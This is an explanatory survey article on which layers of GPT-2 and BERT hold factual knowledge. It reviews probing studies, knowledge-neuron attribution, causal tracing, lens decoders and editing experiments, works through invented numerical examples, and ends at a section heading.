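# Does GPT-2 keep its factual knowledge only in its top layers?

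## What does it mean to ask where GPT-2 keeps a fact?

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the model reliably continues with "Seattle". The answer has to come from the model's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training on web pages adjusted those weights, and nobody entered the fact in a table for the model to look up.

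The weights form a stack of 12 to 48 blocks, depending on the size of the model, and researchers disagree about which blocks hold the facts. Some early studies put them near the top, close to the output. Others found them in the middle or spread over the whole depth. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because the question is ambiguous. "The fact is in block 9" can mean several things, and a researcher can confirm one of them while another is false.

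### Four models and the path of a prompt

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Radford, Wu and colleagues give the dimensions of four versions in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Width is the length of the vector that the model carries for each token (a word or word fragment).

| Version | Blocks | Width | Parameters as published | Upper half of the blocks |
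|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 6–11 |
| medium | 24 | 1024 | 345 million | 12–23 |
| large | 36 | 1280 | 762 million | 18–35 |
| XL | 48 | 1600 | 1,542 million | 24–47 |

OpenAI later corrected its parameter counts (the small model has 124 million), so the same model appears in the literature with two different counts. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023), which deletes selected weights from GPT-2 to suppress chosen facts, mistakenly lists 42 blocks for XL, and the 2024 conference version repeats the error. XL's parameter count fits 48 better. A block has roughly 12 times the square of the width in weights, which is 31 million for XL. With the 82 million in the embedding tables, 48 blocks come to about 1.56 billion parameters and 42 blocks to only 1.37 billion.

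A prompt first becomes a list of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. For each token the model looks up a learned vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. Every block then adds to it twice. The attention sublayer combines information from the current position and earlier ones, and it is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to block $\ell$, with blocks counted from 0, then

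$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. (A normalisation step, which the formula leaves out, rescales the input of each sublayer.) Applying this twelve times gives the vector that leaves the last block of GPT-2 small:

$$x_i^{12} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The final vector is a sum of contributions from the whole stack. Block 11's contribution differs only in that it comes last and can depend on everything below it.

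The output head normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position only. In "A cafe is a", the last token is "a", and its starting vector contains nothing about cafes. Attention has to carry information over from the position of "cafe", either the identity of the word or a property that an earlier block has already looked up.

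### From a triplet to a number

Researchers usually take their test facts from databases that store facts as triplets of head, relation and tail, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant). To test GPT-2 on a triplet, they turn it into a sentence and leave off the tail, as in "A cafe is a ___". The blank has to come last because GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Bayazit and colleagues keep only triplets whose tail is a single token, so they can score each fact with one probability.

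We can measure how well the model does on such a prompt by the correct tail's probability, its rank among all vocabulary entries, and its perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability.

This example uses invented numbers and a five-word vocabulary. The prompt is "A cafe is a ___" and the correct tail is "restaurant". The columns marked "after" show the same model with a few weights deleted, assuming that only the logit of "restaurant" changes.

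| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place | 3.4 | 0.510 | 3.4 | 0.742 |
| restaurant | 3.0 | 0.342 | 0.5 | 0.041 |
| bar | 2.0 | 0.126 | 2.0 | 0.183 |
| map | 0.0 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.025 |
| vehicle | −1.0 | 0.006 | −1.0 | 0.009 |

Before the deletion, "restaurant" has rank 2 and a perplexity of 1/0.342, or 2.9. Afterwards it has rank 3 and a perplexity of 24.5. It helps to have both measures because perplexity rises eightfold while the rank changes by only one place. If the undamaged model gives a second fact, "A chart is a ___" with the tail "map", a probability of 0.01, that fact has a perplexity of 100. The perplexity of the pair is then 17.1, the geometric mean of 2.9 and 100, because perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

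GPT-2's actual results are much worse. On the seven sets of facts that Bayazit and colleagues drew from WordNet, a database that sorts English word senses into categories, the undamaged small model has an average perplexity of 162.4, and the correct tail has an average rank of about 45. A perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per cent, about 300 times that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The model clearly has information about these facts, but it would still usually give a different word first. "GPT-2 knows that a cafe is a restaurant" is therefore shorthand for saying that the model gives "restaurant" a raised probability, and an experimenter who "removes" the fact lowers that probability.

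The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. For every triplet, Bayazit and colleagues tried several templates and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on the tail, so one fact became "A chart is a map" and another "Representation is a kind of creation". When they tested GPT-2 small on targeted facts in other wordings, the average perplexity was 3,231. A fact that the model completes tolerably in one sentence can be nearly absent in a paraphrase, so any claim about where the model keeps that fact also depends on the wording.

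### Storage, readability and dependence

The claim that GPT-2 small keeps "a cafe is a restaurant" in block $L$ could be about storage, readability or dependence. Storage means that the weights of block $L$ hold the association, so that the block takes in a vector representing "cafe" and produces something representing "restaurant". Readability means that a decoder can recover the answer from the activations (the vectors the model computes for a prompt) after block $L$. Dependence means that disturbing what happens at block $L$ changes the model's output.

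These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, at the position of "cafe", the MLP of block 5 adds a vector $v$ that represents "restaurant". Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so $v$ is still part of the sum after block 11 unless one of them adds its negative. Suppose also that an attention head in block 9 copies $v$ to the last position, where the output head turns it into a high logit for "restaurant".

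The fact is then stored only in block 5, but it can be read in more places. At the position of "cafe", a decoder can find the answer after block 5 and after every later block, including block 11, whose weights contributed nothing. At the last position, it can find the answer only from block 9 onwards. The output depends on the MLP of block 5 and on the attention head in block 9, which holds no information about cafes and only passes $v$ along. If the experimenter silences either one, the output fails. But if he replaces the whole vector at the position of "cafe" with noise after block 9, the answer survives as long as no later head draws on that position, even though a decoder could have read "restaurant" from that vector.

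The parts of this invented case are realistic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it, and they report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do delete information. *Talking Heads* documents that early layers of GPT-2 put features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them, though it shows this for items mentioned in the prompt and not for facts from training. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that factual recall works much like the invented case, with MLPs in the middle layers supplying properties of the subject and attention in the higher layers copying them to the last token.

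Each claim has its own kind of experiment. Masks and weight edits test storage by deleting or rewriting weights in chosen blocks and checking how GPT-2's recall of the fact changes. Probing tests readability by training a small model to recover the answer from one layer's activations while GPT-2 stays frozen. Interventions test dependence by corrupting or restoring activations during a run and measuring the change in the output. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is the best-known example of an intervention.

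Masks are an imperfect guide to where a fact is stored. A mask that deletes the copying head in block 9 suppresses "restaurant" as effectively as one that deletes the association in block 5. A successful deletion shows that the model needs those weights to output the fact, but concluding that the weights contain the fact requires further argument.

Readability also has a weakness, because it depends on the decoder. The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output head to a vector from the middle of the stack, skipping the remaining blocks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this works poorly on several models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M, and that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it is biased towards some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, gets better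 predictions from the same activations. So if a decoder fails to recover a fact at block 4, the fact may be absent, or it may be present in a form that this decoder cannot use. A decoder can also recover information that the model leaves out of its answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which lens projections contained facts that the model had been instructed not to reveal.

Weight edits and interventions don't have to agree either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing results are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to overwrite a fact. In their view, tracing shows where the activations carry the information during a run, which is a separate question from where best to change the weights. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model of the same general type as GPT-2.

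### Which facts?

"Fact" covers at least three different things in these experiments. One is an encyclopaedic fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. It concerns a named entity, and there is normally one right answer. GPT-2 had to learn such facts from ordinary web pages, because Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents from the training text. Meng and colleagues use facts of this kind, as do Hase and colleagues, who keep only those that the model completes correctly.

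"A chart is a map" is a category fact, relating two common nouns. It is hard to say when a model gets such a fact wrong. The WordNet entry concerns one particular sense of "chart", but the prompt drops the sense number, so "diagram" would also be a correct continuation of "A chart is a". This ambiguity probably accounts for some of the high perplexities above. It also means that a category fact can overlap with general knowledge of how English speakers use a word, which many parts of the model might share. Bayazit and colleagues use category facts from WordNet and a looser mix from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge ("A fruit can be eaten", "Champagne is a type of wine").

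The prompt can also supply a fact. If the text reads "The Space Needle is in Paris. The Space Needle is in", the model can answer "Paris" by copying it from a few words back, so its weights don't need to associate the Space Needle with Paris. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) looks at how models handle facts and counterfactuals, where a statement in the text can contradict what the model recalls from its weights. The layers that matter for copying may have little to do with where the model stores what it learned in training.

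This matters because nobody has established that all facts take the same route through the layers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results, which rest on short prompts about subjects and objects, may not hold for other forms of knowledge. When a tracing experiment on landmarks points to the middle of GPT-2 and a masking experiment on category words succeeds in its upper half, the two may have tested different kinds of fact.

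## Why did early studies place facts in the top layers?

The idea that a language model stores its facts near the output comes mostly from research on BERT, a transformer that Google released a few months before GPT-2. BERT is an encoder, in which every position can use the words on both sides of it, and it learns in training to fill in masked words in a sentence. GPT-2 is a decoder, in which each position can use only the words up to that point.

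The argument that facts sit in the top layers developed between 2019 and 2021. Probes of BERT in 2019 suggested that the lower layers handle grammar and the upper ones handle meaning. A 2020 study of MLPs reported a similar shift in a decoder. In 2021, a search for individual neurons, the only one of these studies to test facts, placed them in BERT's topmost layers.

### Grammar low, meaning high

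In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for linguistic information in BERT-large, which has 24 blocks. Their probes were small classifiers for eight labelling tasks, including parts of speech, the grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each classifier received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

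They measured depth in two ways. In one, the classifier received a weighted sum of all layers and learned the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ along with the task. The weights add up to 1, so $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$ is the average layer that the classifier relied on. In the other, they trained a series of classifiers with access to layers 0 to $\ell$ and recorded how much the score rose with each extra layer:

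$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

Suppose the scores with access to layers up to 0, 1, 2 and 3 were 60, 80, 88 and 90. The gains would be 20, 8 and 2, and the average layer, weighted by gain, would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2)/30 = 1.4.

Both measures showed the same general order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference. But the depth at which each task appeared depended heavily on the measure. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights clustered in layers 9 to 20. Only the grammatical tasks had a clear location, because information for the semantic tasks generally extended across the whole network. For semantic relations between words, the classifier weighted all layers almost equally, and its score kept improving through nearly all of them.

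In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) report that BERT captures surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in its middle layers and semantics in its top layers. But they also report that subject-verb agreement, a part of syntax, needs deeper layers when the subject and verb are far apart.

The third probing study of that year, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), is closer to GPT-2 because it included the OpenAI transformer, GPT-2's 12-block predecessor, which also reads from left to right. The study ran seventeen tasks on several models, using linear classifiers to find out what a simple decoder could extract. In the transformers, the best layer varied from task to task and was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues also warned against concluding that upper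 layers exist to encode meaning. They thought it more likely that the upper layers contain some semantic information because it happens to help with predicting words.

Because a fact looks like a matter of meaning, it seems a short step from finding that higher layers handle meaning to concluding that they also hold facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) cites Tenney and colleagues as agreeing with its own finding that facts sit near the top. But Tenney and colleagues' probing tasks test how a model interprets the sentence it is given. In one of their examples, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The classifiers for the early layers label "toronto" as a place, and those for later layers change the label to an organisation, once they can identify it as the thing that got smoked. All the evidence for that correction is in the sentence.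 Completing "The capital of Ireland is" requires information that the sentence doesn't contain, and none of these tasks was designed to test for that.

### MLPs as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the argument a mechanism. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

where $x$ is the input vector of width $d$, and $K$ and $V$ are matrices with $d_m$ rows of that width. Geva and colleagues call each row $k_i$ of $K$ a key and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ a value. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with every key. The function $f$ (in their model ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns each product into a coefficient, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. With three keys and dot products of 2, −1 and 0.5, the coefficients are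 2, 0 and 0.5, and the layer adds $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$ to the residual stream. A "neuron" in this literature is one such key-value pair, and its activation is the coefficient. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each block, or 36,864 in all.

On this reading, a key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value promotes the words that tend to follow. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer decoder with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 and classified each pattern as shallow (the same words or word endings) or semantic (the same topic).

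They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Counting layers from 1, shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, the top 44 per cent of the model's depth. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. In a separate test with 1,600 keys, deleting the last word of a text changed the activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys depending less on exact wording.

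To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output embeddings, which amounts to applying the logit lens to a weight vector. They then checked whether each value's top word matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

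This is good evidence that the upper MLPs promote particular next words. It's weaker evidence that they hold more information than the lower ones, because the logit lens can miss information that a lower layer holds in another form. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lower layers of their model may not use the same embedding space as the output.

The patterns are also much broader than facts. "Ends with a time range" and "TV shows" are categories of text, and a key that responds to them doesn't link any particular programme to its network. A single neuron doesn't usually determine the output either. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the top word from the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual value.

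The key-value description is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the MLP as a possible module for retrieving knowledge. It compares the MLP's neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split activations into more interpretable parts.

### The search for knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues built on the idea that MLPs act as memories and looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts. They used BERT-base, which has 12 blocks and the same number of MLP neurons as GPT-2 small. Their test set contained 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The relations had an average of 8.63 sentence templates each, with the answer left blank for BERT to fill in.

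They scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer. Let $P(w)$ be that probability when the experimenter fixes neuron $i$ at activation $w$, and let $\bar w$ be the activation the neuron normally has on this prompt. The score is

$$\text{Attr}(i) = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the derivative of $P$. This method is called integrated gradients. One raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation and adds up the effect on the answer along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. For a single neuron the exact integral is simply $P(\bar w) - P(0)$. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.34 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.06.

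A high-scoring neuron might respond to the syntax of a prompt instead of the fact, so Dai and colleagues compared neurons across paraphrased templates. For each template they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, and then kept only those that appeared in more than a certain share of the templates. They started with a share of 70 per cent and raised or lowered it in steps of five percentage points until the facts in a relation had an average of two to five neurons each.

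"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's topmost layers. Its three detailed examples are Ireland's capital, a footballer's birthplace and Kuwait's continent. Eight of the nine neurons in these examples are in layers 9 to 11, and the ninth is in layer 6. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

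Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17 per cent. Neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect (setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent). In text that Dai and colleagues collected from the web, the fact's neurons had a mean activation of 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject.

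These neurons do affect the facts, but the 29 per cent fall is relative. It would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, and the correct answer could easily remain the top prediction. Suppression also isn't an independent check on how the neurons were selected, because the selection score already measures the effect of setting a single neuron to zero. A harder test was to rewrite the values so that BERT would give a different answer, such as another city as the capital. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

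Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter until it returned between two and five neurons, so the small number doesn't show that a fact depends on only four. Many other neurons may make smaller contributions that the thresholds exclude.

A more serious problem with the top-layer result is that Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. In "The capital of Ireland is ___", no neuron at the blank can respond to Ireland in particular until attention has brought information about Ireland there. A search confined to this position will therefore tend to find fact-specific neurons in late layers, even if an earlier MLP looked up the relevant properties at the position of "Ireland". In the invented cafe example, such a search would miss the MLP of block 5. Meng and colleagues, who also restored activations at the subject's position in GPT-2 XL, found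 an influential site in the middle layers.

The choice of score can have a similar effect. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compares several scores on GPT2-large and Llama-7B. Ranking neurons by the increase in probability selected only layers 23 to 31, while two other scores selected layers 17 to 31. These layer numbers fit Llama-7B, which has 32 layers. One possible reason for the difference is the shape of the softmax function. If a neuron adds 2 to an answer's logit, a probability of 0.1 per cent rises to 0.7 per cent, while a probability of 30 per cent rises to 76 per cent. A score that measures the rise in probability at the point where a neuron adds its output therefore favours late neurons, which act when the answer is already fairly probable.

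Researchers continue to use the approach. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a variant of integrated gradients as its baseline for locating knowledge neurons.

### Grammar turns up in the same place

If BERT's topmost layers are special because they store facts, a search for something other than facts should point to other layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They treated the correct form as the answer and looked for the neurons that promoted it.

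In BERT-base they traced the number of a determiner (singular or plural) to two neurons. One, in block 9, appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for none paired with "this" or "that". The other, in block 10, showed the reverse pattern less consistently. Setting the block 9 neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural determiners in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which they had not used in the search.

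These blocks are in the top quarter of BERT, where Dai and colleagues had found most of their fact neurons. When Niu and colleagues plotted the layers for both grammar and facts, the two had much the same distribution. This contradicts the probing studies, which put grammar lower. It also agrees with an earlier paper, *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), in which Niu, Lu and Penn argued that layers are a poor way to explain how a model divides up syntax and meaning. The studies did measure different things, since a probe can detect grammatical information in an early layer even if the neurons that most affect the final choice of word come late. But the method used to find fact neurons finds neurons at the top of BERT for whatever word the model is about to produce, not only for facts.

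Niu and colleagues also doubt that such neurons contain knowledge. Suppressing the plural neuron reduced the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing it also had little effect on BERT's choices. In the most affected set of sentence pairs, the share of cases in which the model preferred the correct form fell from 100 per cent to 94.8 per cent.

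Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. If a raised probability is enough, a pattern that raises "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" stores the fact. Niu and colleagues also expect the model to apply a fact consistently. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should agree that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. When they edited GPT-2 XL with Meng and colleagues' method, the edit succeeded in over 96 per cent of cases on the original prompts, but far less often when they reversed the relation or substituted a synonym.

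### From BERT to GPT-2

Niu and colleagues ran the same search on GPT-2 small, where the parallel between grammar and facts is much weaker. They used a number called $R^2$ to measure how consistently a phenomenon uses the same neurons. $R^2$ is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of attribution scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

| Model | $R^2$ for determiner agreement | $R^2$ for factual relations |
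|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |

In BERT the grammatical values fall within the range of the factual ones, but in GPT-2 they are all below it. "Grammar localises just as facts do" is therefore a fair summary for BERT but not for GPT-2, at least for agreement between determiner and noun.

The neurons are also in different layers. For ordinary determiner agreement in GPT-2 small, 21 of the 30 neurons that Niu and colleagues list are in block 0, the bottom layer. When an adjective comes between determiner and noun, as in "those lucky guys", only 1 of 25 is in block 0. For agreement between a regular subject and its verb, 13 of 15 are in the last two blocks. Distance probably explains some of this. If the determiner is the last word before the noun, a neuron in the first block can read "those" directly, but with an adjective in between,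 attention has to carry the information forward first. Distance can't explain all of it, because for irregular nouns without an adjective only 4 of 18 neurons are in block 0. The same method therefore finds grammatical agreement at either end of GPT-2, depending on the sentence. Niu and colleagues plot the layers of fact neurons only for BERT, so their work doesn't show where this method would find GPT-2's facts.

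Small groups of neurons do matter for facts in GPT-2. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* reports that setting the ten highest-scoring neurons in GPT2-large to zero cut the average probability of the correct answer from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent. But editing facts through knowledge neurons works badly in GPT-J, the one decoder-only model for which Niu and colleagues quote results. It produced the desired answer in 11.34 per cent of cases on one set of facts and 1.66 per cent on another, compared with 22.51 and 47.86 per cent in T5-XL, which has both an encoder and a decoder.

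Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) compare layers more directly in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models to judge whether a claim is true, then changed the verdict on single claims and tested whether the change carried over to a paraphrase, in the same language or another. Their encoders included mBERT, a multilingual BERT with 12 blocks, and their decoder was BLOOM-560M, which has 24. The editing method, MEND, uses an additional network to turn one corrected example into a weight change, and they let it change only four blocks at a time. The table gives the percentage of edits that carried over in models trained on English claims. The averages cover all 36 combinations of six languages.

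| Edited blocks | mBERT, average | mBERT, English to English | BLOOM, average | BLOOM, English to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 70.23 | 91.79 | 61.16 | 87.93 |
| Middle four | 77.93 | 96.56 | 69.99 | 93.04 |
| Last four | 78.74 | 99.67 | 59.19 | 85.83 |

Beniwal and colleagues take their results as evidence that encoders and decoders store knowledge in different places. The evidence for decoders is fairly convincing. In BLOOM, the middle blocks score almost 11 points higher than the last ones, and they score higher for edits in each of the six languages. The last blocks average 59, which is not far above chance because there are only two possible verdicts.

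Even in the encoder, a model of BERT's type, the evidence that facts sit in the top layers is weak. The last blocks lead by only 0.8 points overall. Edits in Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali carried over better from the last blocks, but edits in English, French and Spanish carried over better from the middle.

Changing a true-or-false verdict is also a different task from recalling "Seattle", and BLOOM is a different model from GPT-2. As Hase and colleagues warn, the best place to edit a fact may not be where the model keeps it. Still, under the same editing method, the last four blocks gave the best average in the encoder and the worst in the decoder, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-2 resembles BERT.

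## What do layer-by-layer probes find, and what can they prove?

The layer-by-layer probes of 2019 tested grammar and sentence meaning, not facts. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) trained a separate probe for each of the 12 layers of BERT-base and used it to complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___". They report that BERT's last layer misses many facts that a probe can read from an earlier layer. They also report that factual knowledge grows fastest in the last third of the stack, and they conclude that BERT stores it mostly there. These findings can both be true, largely because of how Wallat and colleagues counted.

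### A decoding head for every layer

The test sentences come from LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019 in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Each sentence is missing one word, which is always a single token. LAMA has four sets of sentences. The largest, T-REx, matches Wikipedia text with 41 relations from the Wikidata database. Google-RE covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. The other two are ConceptNet and Squad, which contains rewritten questions from a reading-comprehension dataset.

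Petroni and colleagues used BERT's own output head, which takes only the last layer's vectors as input. BERT's training had fitted the head to those vectors, so Wallat and colleagues could not simply attach it to other layers. Instead, they froze BERT and trained a separate copy of the head for each layer to fill in masked words in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They used the LAMA sentences only for testing. Each head takes the 768 numbers at the masked position, transforms them and scores about 30,000 vocabulary entries. It has about 24 million parameters, over a fifth of the combined total for BERT and one head.

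The score is the percentage of facts for which the head ranks the correct word first. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Set | Facts | Example | Last layer | All layers together | Share missed by the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 34,017 | The capital of Germany is ___ (Berlin) | 29 | 34 | 15% |
| Google-RE | 5,528 | Eyolf Kleven was born in ___ (Copenhagen) | 10 | 15 | 33% |
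| ConceptNet | 12,514 | Rocks are ___ (solid) | 15 | 21 | 29% |
| Squad | 305 | Nathan Alterman was a ___ (poet) | 13 | 20 | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues report that, on T-REx, the last layer misses 18 per cent of the facts that all the layers together get right, slightly more than the rounded scores allow. Their figure of about 33 per cent for the other sets fits the table. The abstract gives a range of 17 to 60 per cent. BERT's share isn't near 60 per cent on any set, but a version fine-tuned for question answering reaches it on T-REx, where its last layer gets 6 per cent of the facts right and all its layers together get 15 per cent. The range therefore probably includes the fine-tuned models.

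The average score rose steadily from layer to layer, and almost exponentially after layer 8 (counting from 1). For nearly 15 per cent of the T-REx relations, the score roughly doubled in the last layer. Individual relations could differ considerably from the average. The heads could identify "official language of" only in the last two layers, could no longer identify "member of" in the last layers, and never identified "diplomatic relation".

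An invented example with ten facts, A to J, shows that the last layer can be the best one and still miss many of the facts.

| Layer | Facts that the head gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B | 20% |
| 10 | A, C, D | 30% |
| 12 | A, C, E, F, G | 50% |

The score climbs steeply and is highest in layer 12, but layer 12 misses two (B and D) of the seven facts that the three heads get right between them, or 29 per cent. Similarly, BERT's last layer is the best single layer for reading T-REx facts, and it recovers about 85 per cent of what all 12 heads recover between them. "Predominantly stored in the last few layers" describes the steep climb, but only the earlier heads get the remaining 15 per cent right.

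### Twelve chances against one

Wallat and colleagues define the total knowledge in BERT as

$$\mathcal{P}@1 = \max_{\ell}\; P^{\ell}@1$$

where $P^{\ell}@1$ is the score of layer $\ell$. Read literally, this is the score of the best single layer. In the invented example it would be 50 per cent, and the last layer would miss nothing.

The published totals can't come from this formula. ConceptNet isn't divided into relations, so each layer has one average, and an earlier layer would have to beat the last one by six points to produce the published total. That is hard to reconcile with a score that rises steadily. On T-REx, Wallat and colleagues average over relations, and an earlier layer beats the last one in only three of the 41 relations (7 per cent). The last layer would have to trail by about 68 points in each of those three to move the average by five. The totals almost certainly count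 a fact as known if any of the 12 heads ranks the right word first, which is roughly how the paper describes them.

In the extended version of *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) repeat the layer results and the formula, but they also compare BERT with its fine-tuned versions fact by fact. In that comparison, they explicitly count a fact as known if any layer predicts it correctly.

This way of counting gives BERT as a whole 12 chances at each fact and the last layer only one. If every head had an independent 2 per cent chance of predicting a fact correctly, at least one of the 12 heads would be right for $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or 21.5 per cent, of facts. Neighbouring layers are similar, so real heads make many of the same predictions and the true inflation must be smaller. It could still be substantial for relations with few possible answers. If the head for layer 6 predicted "Europe"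 for every question about continents and the head for layer 7 always predicted "Asia", they would together get most countries right without using any information about the country.

A fairer comparison would train 12 heads on the last layer from different random starting points and count a fact if any of them got it right. If these heads together also found 34 per cent of the T-REx facts, the earlier layers would have added nothing.

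Some of the facts that the last layer misses could probably be read from earlier layers. When BERT completes "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the head for layer 10 ranks "Philadelphia" first, while the head for the last layer ranks it 26th. But most people wouldn't call this forgetting, because a rank of 26th among 30,000 words means the last layer still has a lot of information about the answer.

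Other features of the design favour the last layer. BERT was trained to predict masked words, which is also what the probes test, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that this can partly explain good scores in the last layers. The last layer's head also started as BERT's own, which was already trained on that layer's vectors, while the heads for the lower layers had only two million tokens to adjust. It is unclear whether this advantage mattered. Wallat and colleagues reported in 2020 that heads with random starting values did worse on the last few layers, but in 2021 they reported that such heads took longer to train and showed no significant difference in performance.

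The fine-tuned models show how much the top-layer scores depend on the model's most recent task. Up to layer 6, they all had nearly as much factual knowledge as BERT, but then they diverged. On T-REx, the last layer's score fell from 29 per cent to 6 after training on question answering, where the answer is always somewhere in the text. It fell only to 23 after training to rank passages by relevance. Further training on masked words from a new collection of text also lowered the score, to 14 or 15, so the task isn't the only influence.

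Each head has 24 million parameters, so it could also learn facts itself, especially since it was trained on Wikipedia, the source of most of the test facts. This can't by itself explain the growth between layers, because every layer's head had the same size and training text. But it could contribute once the masked position contains enough information to identify the subject, because the head could then supply an association that BERT had not yet made.

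The heads read only the masked position, so they have the same limitation as the search for knowledge neurons. *BERTnesia* is good evidence that facts become readable at that position mainly in BERT's top third, but it can't show which blocks' weights supply those facts.

### Reading GPT-2 with lenses

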